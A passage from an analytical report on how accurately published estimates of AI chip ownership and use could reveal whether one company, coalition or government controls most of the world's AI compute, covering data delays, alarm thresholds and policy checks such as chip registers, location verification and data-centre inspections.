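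Even a correct record of a lease can mislead readers if it doesn't show when the lease began. Epoch AI's list of record-setting data centres names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in entries for September 2024 and February 2025, although Anthropic didn't agree to rent the site until 2026. A reader who used that list to add up each company's compute by date would credit Anthropic with the site's compute, up to 200,000 H100e, more than a year too early.

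A company can rent computing capacity to others while also renting it from them. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic, and it also rents capacity from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. To avoid counting a chip for two users, Epoch AI excludes the chips that Google rents to others when it estimates Google DeepMind's compute. An estimator who added the chips a company rents from others to all the chips it owns, without subtracting those it rents out, could find a majority that doesn't exist.

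### Coalitions

Groups of companies are much closer to a majority. Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. They compete with one another, so nobody treats them as a single actor, but an agreement among them would create a majority even if no chips moved.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon very likely had more than half of the world's compute between them. The five hyperscalers had about 14.2 million H100e in total, of which Meta owned about 2.3 million. The other three would have lacked a majority only if Oracle owned over 1.9 million, and Oracle bought only a little over 500,000 in the first three quarters of 2025. No two companies could have had a majority, because Google had about 5 million and every other company had less.

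The four other than Google had about 9.2 million H100e, or 46%, which is close enough to half that measurement error could hide a majority. The crossing test gives about a 5% chance that they had a majority if σ is 0.1, and about 21% if σ is 0.2.

The answer is even less certain for the five leading AI developers. They used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, and their combined share depends on how many chips were running. The table applies the crossing test to them, assuming that the errors in the five estimates are independent and that the number of running chips is exactly as shown.

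| Chips running (H100e) | Share used by the five developers | Chance that they used more than half |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 38% | less than 1% |
| 14 million | 44% | about 10% |
| 12 million | 51% | about 57% |

The delay between a chip's sale and its operation therefore matters more than any developer's interval. If chips usually take two quarters to install, a group of five companies may already have been using most of the world's running AI compute, and no one could tell from the published data whether they were.

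Chip counts can show which groups would have a majority if they acted together, but not whether they are acting together. Evidence of that would be in contracts, shared investors or orders from a government. Two companies with a secret agreement to pool their chips would still appear as competitors, however accurate the counts were.

### How old the data are

The calculations so far assume that everyone sees the estimates immediately. The actual delays range from a few weeks to most of a year.

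| Subject | Period | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU shipments | third quarter of 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 5 weeks |
| First estimate of the world total | sales to about September 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 3 months |
| Owners | end of 2025 | 6 April 2026 | 3 months |
| Users | end of 2025 | 9 September 2026 | 8 months |
| Servers in the Supermicro smuggling case | April and May 2025 | March 2026 | 10 to 11 months |

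A figure also keeps aging until another replaces it. If an estimator publishes ownership data every quarter with a three-month delay, readers rely on figures almost six months old just before each update. The delay can be longer for the public than for officials. In the Supermicro case, the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment became public, according to Epoch AI.

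A delay in the data matters only if the actor's stock is growing at a different rate from everyone else's. If both double every year, the actor's share stays the same and old data give the right answer. Suppose the actor's stock triples each year while the rest doubles, so that the ratio of A to R grows by half each year. Over ten months, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.5^(10/12), or about 1.40. Data that are ten months old would therefore show the actor at 42% when its true share reached 50%, and at 50% when its true share was 58%.

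### How fast could anyone cross by buying chips?

An actor can't buy more chips than the world makes, which limits how much a delay can hide. If the total stock grows about 2.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for quarterly sales, it doubles in about nine months. An actor that began with no chips would need about that long to reach half, even if it bought every AI chip sold in the meantime.

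| Share at the start | Shortest time to reach half, buying every chip | Share of all sales needed to reach half in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 months | 83% |
| 10% | 8 months | 77% |
| 25% | 5 months | 67% |
| 40% | 2 months | 57% |
| 45% | 1 month | 53% |

If Google owned 25% of AI compute, it could not buy a majority on the open market within three months, so accurate ownership data three months old would not miss one. Data a year old could in theory, but Google would have had to buy two-thirds of all the compute sold that year, and most of its competitors would have noticed that they couldn't get chips.

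To have reached a majority since the last ownership figures, Google would have needed about 73% of the compute the world bought in the first nine months of 2026. Extrapolating from sales gives a world total of about 42 million H100e at the end of September, including roughly 22 million bought in those nine months. Google would have needed about 16 million of those to reach 21 million, half the world total.

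Shipment evidence suggests that Google got far fewer. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to about 3 million H100e in the second and third quarters combined. If first-quarter shipments were about the same as the 1 million or so at the end of 2025, the nine-month total was about 4 million. If Google kept its usual share of Nvidia's sales, it might also have bought 1.3 million H100e from Nvidia. It would then own a little over 10 million of the 42 million, about a quarter, as before. Its true share is probably somewhat lower, because some of the TPUs belong to Anthropic.

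### How long would a majority stay hidden?

A publication delay hides a crossing only until the next data appear, but an error that persists across releases can hide it for much longer. Suppose published figures always understate an actor's stock, so that they show 45% when its true share is 50%. The figures will reach 50% only after the true ratio of A to R has grown by 22%. How long that takes depends on how much faster the actor grows than everyone else. The table adds a three-month publication delay.

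| Yearly growth in the ratio of A to R | Time until the data show a majority | True share by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 28 months | 56% |
| 1.25 times | 14 months | 56% |
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 57% |
| 2 times | 6 months | 59% |

The more slowly an actor gains ground, the longer its majority can therefore stay hidden. If the ratio grows by only 10% a year, more than two years pass before the data show a majority, even though the error is no larger. A fast-growing actor's majority is detected sooner but is larger by then.

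Errors may not last 28 months. Epoch AI corrected its double counting of Oracle's chips within nine days, and a disclosure by a chip maker can correct years of estimates at once. The understated figure of 45% would also be a warning, because at σ = 0.2 the crossing test would already give a 16% chance of a majority, which readers would miss if they looked only at the central estimate.

### Mergers and seizures

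Buying new chips is slow because factories have to make them first, but a merger or a government order can transfer existing chips in a day. When one company buys another, the acquired chips move from R to A, so A gains on R by twice the amount transferred. Two companies with 26% and 25% would have a majority as soon as they merged, but a database that still listed them separately would show neither above 26%.

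Names in the data lag behind mergers. After SpaceX merged with xAI, Epoch AI kept listing the chips under xAI's name for a time, partly because xAI seemed to operate fairly independently. That merger was public, and the holding was only about 550,000 H100e. A merger large enough to create a majority would also be public, and competition authorities would probably examine it for months. On the figures for the end of 2025, no single acquisition could have taken Google past half, because no other company owned the 5 million H100e it needed.

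Smaller deals would attract less attention. An investor could take control of dozens of small cloud companies one at a time, or a lender could take over the chips that borrowers had pledged as collateral. The chips in "Other" could change hands this way without altering any published total. They would be enough to give a majority to an actor that started with 40% of compute, but not to one that started with 25%.

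If a government ordered companies to let it use their chips, ownership data might never show the change, even in later releases, because the companies would still own the chips. To keep the companies' customers from noticing, the government would have to leave most of the customers' work running, which would limit how much of the compute it could use.

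## Where should a warning line be set, and what checks would help?

An alarm that goes off only when an actor's estimated share reaches 50% would miss about half of the actors that had just gained a majority, because the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. A reliable alarm has to go off at a lower share, and how much lower depends on the size of the errors.

### Leaving room for error

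Measurement laboratories have a standard way to set such a line. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012, also known as JCGM 106), a guide from a joint committee of international measurement bodies, explains how to test whether an item meets a limit. Suppose waste water may contain no more than 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. A sample that measures just under 10 has almost a 50% chance of exceeding the limit, so a cautious laboratory might accept only samples that measure 9 or less. The guide calls the space between 9 and 10 a guard band. A common rule makes the band two standard deviations wide, which keeps the chance of wrongly accepting a sample to at most 2.3%.

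For compute, the limit is half of the world's stock, and σ is the typical error in the logarithm of A/R, the ratio of the actor's stock to everyone else's. For a 5% risk of a missed crossing, the alarm should go off at an estimated share of

1 / (1 + exp(1.645σ)).

The 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, in which 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. An actor with exactly half the world's compute would therefore appear below the alarm line one time in twenty.

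The last four columns of the table give the chance of a false alarm for actors whose true share is below half.

| σ | Alarm share | True share 45% | True share 40% | True share 35% | True share 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 36% | less than 1% | almost zero | almost zero |
| 0.2 | 42% | 74% | 35% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 84% | 62% | 34% | 12% |

Google's estimated 25% is well below all three alarm lines.

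The formula assumes that the data are current. Suppose σ is 0.2, the figures are six months old and the ratio of the actor's compute to everyone else's grows by 50% a year. The warning line then has to be set at 37% instead of 42%. If a government would need another year to respond to a majority, the line falls to 28%. That is close to Google's share, although Google's ratio doesn't seem to be growing nearly that fast.

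A guard band covers only the errors that σ includes. JCGM 106 assumes that the laboratory has corrected every significant systematic error it knows about, but a laboratory can't correct an error it hasn't found. The error that Epoch AI corrected in January 2026 in its count of Google's TPUs could have made a TPU owner's 50% share look like 42%, too low to set off an alarm at 46%.

### Who pays for each mistake?

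A false alarm mainly harms the company named, which has to answer investigators and perhaps open its records to them. If a crossing goes unnoticed, everyone else loses time in which they could have pooled their chips, blocked a merger or passed a law.

If a missed crossing does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, raising the alarm is worthwhile when the chance of a majority exceeds F / (F + M). A threshold of 5% is therefore right if a missed crossing is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. Nobody has measured either harm, and JCGM 106 leaves such choices to business or policy.

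The harm done by an error also depends on what happens after the alarm. JCGM 106 gives the example of police who use a radar that is typically off by 2% and want to be 99.9% sure before they issue a ticket. Where the limit is 100 km/h, they should wait for a reading of about 107. Similarly, if σ were 0.2, a court that wanted to be 95% sure of a majority before it ordered a company to sell chips would wait for an estimated share of 58%. Investigators could start asking questions at 42%. Between those two lines, the most useful response is to measure better. Cutting σ to 0.1 would move the lines to 46% and 54%.

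### Actors that know where the line is

Unlike waste water tested in a laboratory, a company can react to the rules. If it is close to a published line, it has reason to under-report its chips, buy through subsidiaries or rent instead of buying. The resulting errors would all make its estimated share too low, and a σ based on honest mistakes would be too small.

Suppose a company has 10.4 million of the world's 20 million H100e, or 52%. To appear just below a warning line of 42%, it would have to get about 2 million H100e credited to other owners, or keep about 3.5 million out of both its own total and the world total. With the line at 38%, it would have to get 2.8 million credited to others or keep 4.5 million out of both totals. Lowering the line makes evasion harder but causes many more false alarms.

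American export law already has lines like this. An older rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the compute, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company that rented 45% of each of 20 equal sites would stay under that limit and still use as much compute as nine whole sites. The rule of November 2026 on renting to Chinese companies is meant to prevent this. Its limit of about 760 H100s applies to the total across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as one.

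Several independent measures are harder to falsify than one. A company that under-reports its chips would also need matching sales figures from the chip maker, false customs entries and an explanation for its power use. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists recommends checking company announcements and building permits against satellite images.

How much a mismatch proves depends on how precise the measures are. Suppose a share is estimated at 42% from company records and 52% from buildings and power use. If σ is 0.2 for both measures and their errors are unrelated, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time, which justifies questions but not an accusation. If σ is 0.1 for both, it would occur about 0.2% of the time.

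Independent measures are much better at detecting a misstated amount of compute than a misstated owner. If a front company buys real chips and runs them in a real building, the records can all be accurate except for the owner's name. The measures would then agree with one another but attribute the compute to the wrong owner.

### Which check reduces which error?

The table matches each proposed check with the error it would mainly reduce. The error sizes come from earlier sections and are estimates for the end of 2025.

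| Check | Main error | Size (H100e) | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of owners and resales | unnamed owners in "Other" | 3.3 million | no general register, but some monthly reports required |
| Location verification | smuggled chips | 290,000 to 1.6 million | American bill pending |
| Customer identification by cloud companies | chips rented by Chinese companies | 670,000 to 9 million, probably near the low end | American rule in force for data centres abroad |
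| Data-centre reporting and inspection | chips sold but not yet running | 4 to 8 million | EU energy reports required |
| Tracking of memory and packaging | chips missing from every count | up to about 3 million | American export rules in force, but no public count |
| Protection for whistleblowers | secret owners and agreements | unknown | American bill passed by the Senate |

For an actor near half of the world's AI compute, knowing who owns the chips in "Other" would matter more than tracking smuggled chips. Smuggled chips are a small part of the world total, though the US government gives smuggling the most attention.

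### Registers of owners

CNAS proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. CNAS argued that BIS could do this under its existing powers. A register of these notices would track chips through resales, which sales data can't do.

The closest measure in force is part of the November rule. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts customers with an American parent company if the supplier reports the shipments every month. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must identify the product, quantity, computing power, destination and each party's ultimate parent. The reports give BIS, within about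 a month, almost all the information needed to estimate ownership.

The reports go to BIS rather than to the public, and they don't cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. Companies have good reason to want secrecy because competitors can infer from the size of a chip order how much a company plans to expand. BIS could publish only the totals for the largest owners, which would reveal less. If it published nothing, American officials might see a company approach half while other governments still relied on outside estimates.

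### Location checks in chips

Timing a chip's reply to a message from a server in a known place is a way to check the chip's location. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip can't be more than 1,000 km away, so it isn't in mainland China. The chip's operator could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer unless a machine nearer the server could answer in its place.

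Nvidia has built software that uses this delay to locate chips. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* doubts that it can locate a chip more precisely than by country. When Nvidia first announced the tool, it was optional, and the company said the tool could only read data and could not shut down a chip (HWSW's *Nehezíti az Nvidia a chipcsempészek dolgát*, "Nvidia makes chip smugglers' work harder").

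On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States, so that BIS can audit where their chips are. The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That is about 2% of the number Nvidia sold in 2025 alone.

The Chip Security Act would go further by making the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Chip makers would also have to report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Congressional leaders have agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not passed the defence bill by early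 December. In November the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Nvidia's main objection to such measures has been security. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in 2025 that any secret way into a chip is a weakness that attackers could use. This argument is strong against a remote off switch but weaker against software that only reports a location, especially since Nvidia has published the code for outsiders to inspect. However, a list of where the world's AI chips are would itself be worth stealing. An industry group that includes Nvidia also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland, though Nvidia has since begun to require it from some customers.

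The Chinese government also has a security concern, and in 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 chip contained backdoors. Few governments would want a foreign company to know where their most important computers are. A Chinese rule against software that reports chips' locations would leave a gap in the data on China, which is the data Washington most wants.

Nvidia also argues that smuggling is too small to matter. It says that recent court cases involve less than 0.5% of the controlled products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Court cases include only detected smuggling, and Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling is about 3% of the world's compute. But Nvidia is right that smuggling on this scale could hardly create a majority.

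The same article describes a way to find chips without the owner's help. The Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 banned B300s on the network of state-owned China Telecom through Nvidia monitoring software that outsiders could reach. Lava couldn't tell where the chips were. The method works only when operators carelessly leave such software exposed, and they can block it by closing off access.

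### Cloud customers

Ownership records don't show who rents a chip, so cloud companies would have to identify their customers and the companies that control them. The November rule makes chip suppliers responsible for checking this too. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when someone rents chips to train models for a Chinese company. This should make it harder for the company to hide behind an intermediary.

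The rule covers chips already installed. Data centres that rent more than the limit to Chinese companies need a licence by mid-February 2027 to continue. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS will take comments on the rule until 19 January and could still change it.

American lawyers question whether BIS has the power to do all this. BIS used to advise that export rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such rentals. WilmerHale notes that Congress has not passed that bill. The AI Overwatch Act, also due to go into the defence bill, contains provisions on remote access that might remove some of the doubt.

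Cloud companies object to the cost, because a supplier may now have to ask about its customers' customers. An earlier American rule, never enforced and now withdrawn, would have let companies export more than twice the limit without a licence. Another objection concerns sovereignty, since a Malaysian company may need the US government's permission to rent out chips it already owns in Malaysia.

The US government has tried to apply similar checks inside China. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 there, it required Chinese buyers to screen their customers. The screening must cover remote users, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). US officials would find it hard to verify this screening, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China.

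### Reports and inspections at data centres

Regular reports from data centres could show how many chips are running, which sales data can't. The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use every year. That powers only about 600 H100e, so the rule covers almost any site that matters here. But the reports omit which chips a site has and who uses them, and sites that serve only defence are exempt.

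Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With both figures, an official could notice a company that imported 50,000 chips but used too little electricity to run them.

Inspectors can test a site's reported chip list without checking every chip. If 10% of the listed chips are missing, an inspector who picks 30 chips from the list at random and looks for them has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. This check can't detect extra chips in a room that the operator hasn't declared.

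Nvidia already inspects some customers' sites, but it has a conflict of interest because it earns money from those customers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had counted every chip at the cloud company Megaspeed. In November 2026 Nvidia would not say whether it had returned for the new inspections it promised in December 2025, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) ("Nvidia will require cloud partners to track their chips").

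### Memory, packaging and insiders

A register can't include a chip that its maker never declares, but factories could report the parts that went into it. The United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024 (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added checks for the factories that make and package advanced chips (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025).

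The November rule tightened those checks. American law presumes that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and factories now have fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer has a Chinese parent company. The change is meant to prevent another case like Sophgo, through which Huawei obtained wafers from TSMC. The rules regulate sales, but none produces a public count of memory or packaging. They also do little to restrict chips that Huawei makes entirely from Chinese parts.

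Insiders may be the only source of evidence about a front company or a secret agreement. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations 10% to 30% of the resulting fines and forbid their employers to punish them, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On a fine of $200 million, which CNAS considers possible in a large smuggling case, the reward would be $20 million to $60 million. The bill has passed the Senate and gone to the House of Representatives, but it isn't one of the three chip bills due to go into the defence bill.

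These rewards would apply only to export violations. An employee who revealed that an American company secretly controlled dozens of small cloud companies in the United States would get no reward, because the chips would never have left the country.

### Orders that leave ownership unchanged

None of these checks would reliably show that a government had begun to command chips it doesn't own, because the chips' owners, location and power use would hardly change. An alarm based on location wouldn't help either, because the United States already hosts far more than half of the world's AI compute.

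Customer records could show a government agency taking over capacity, but in the American system those records go to the government. The checks now in force or before Congress would therefore help the US government notice a majority held by a company or a foreign state, but would do much less to help anyone else notice a majority held by the US government. Other countries would need their own inspectors, or evidence from the cloud companies' customers and employees.
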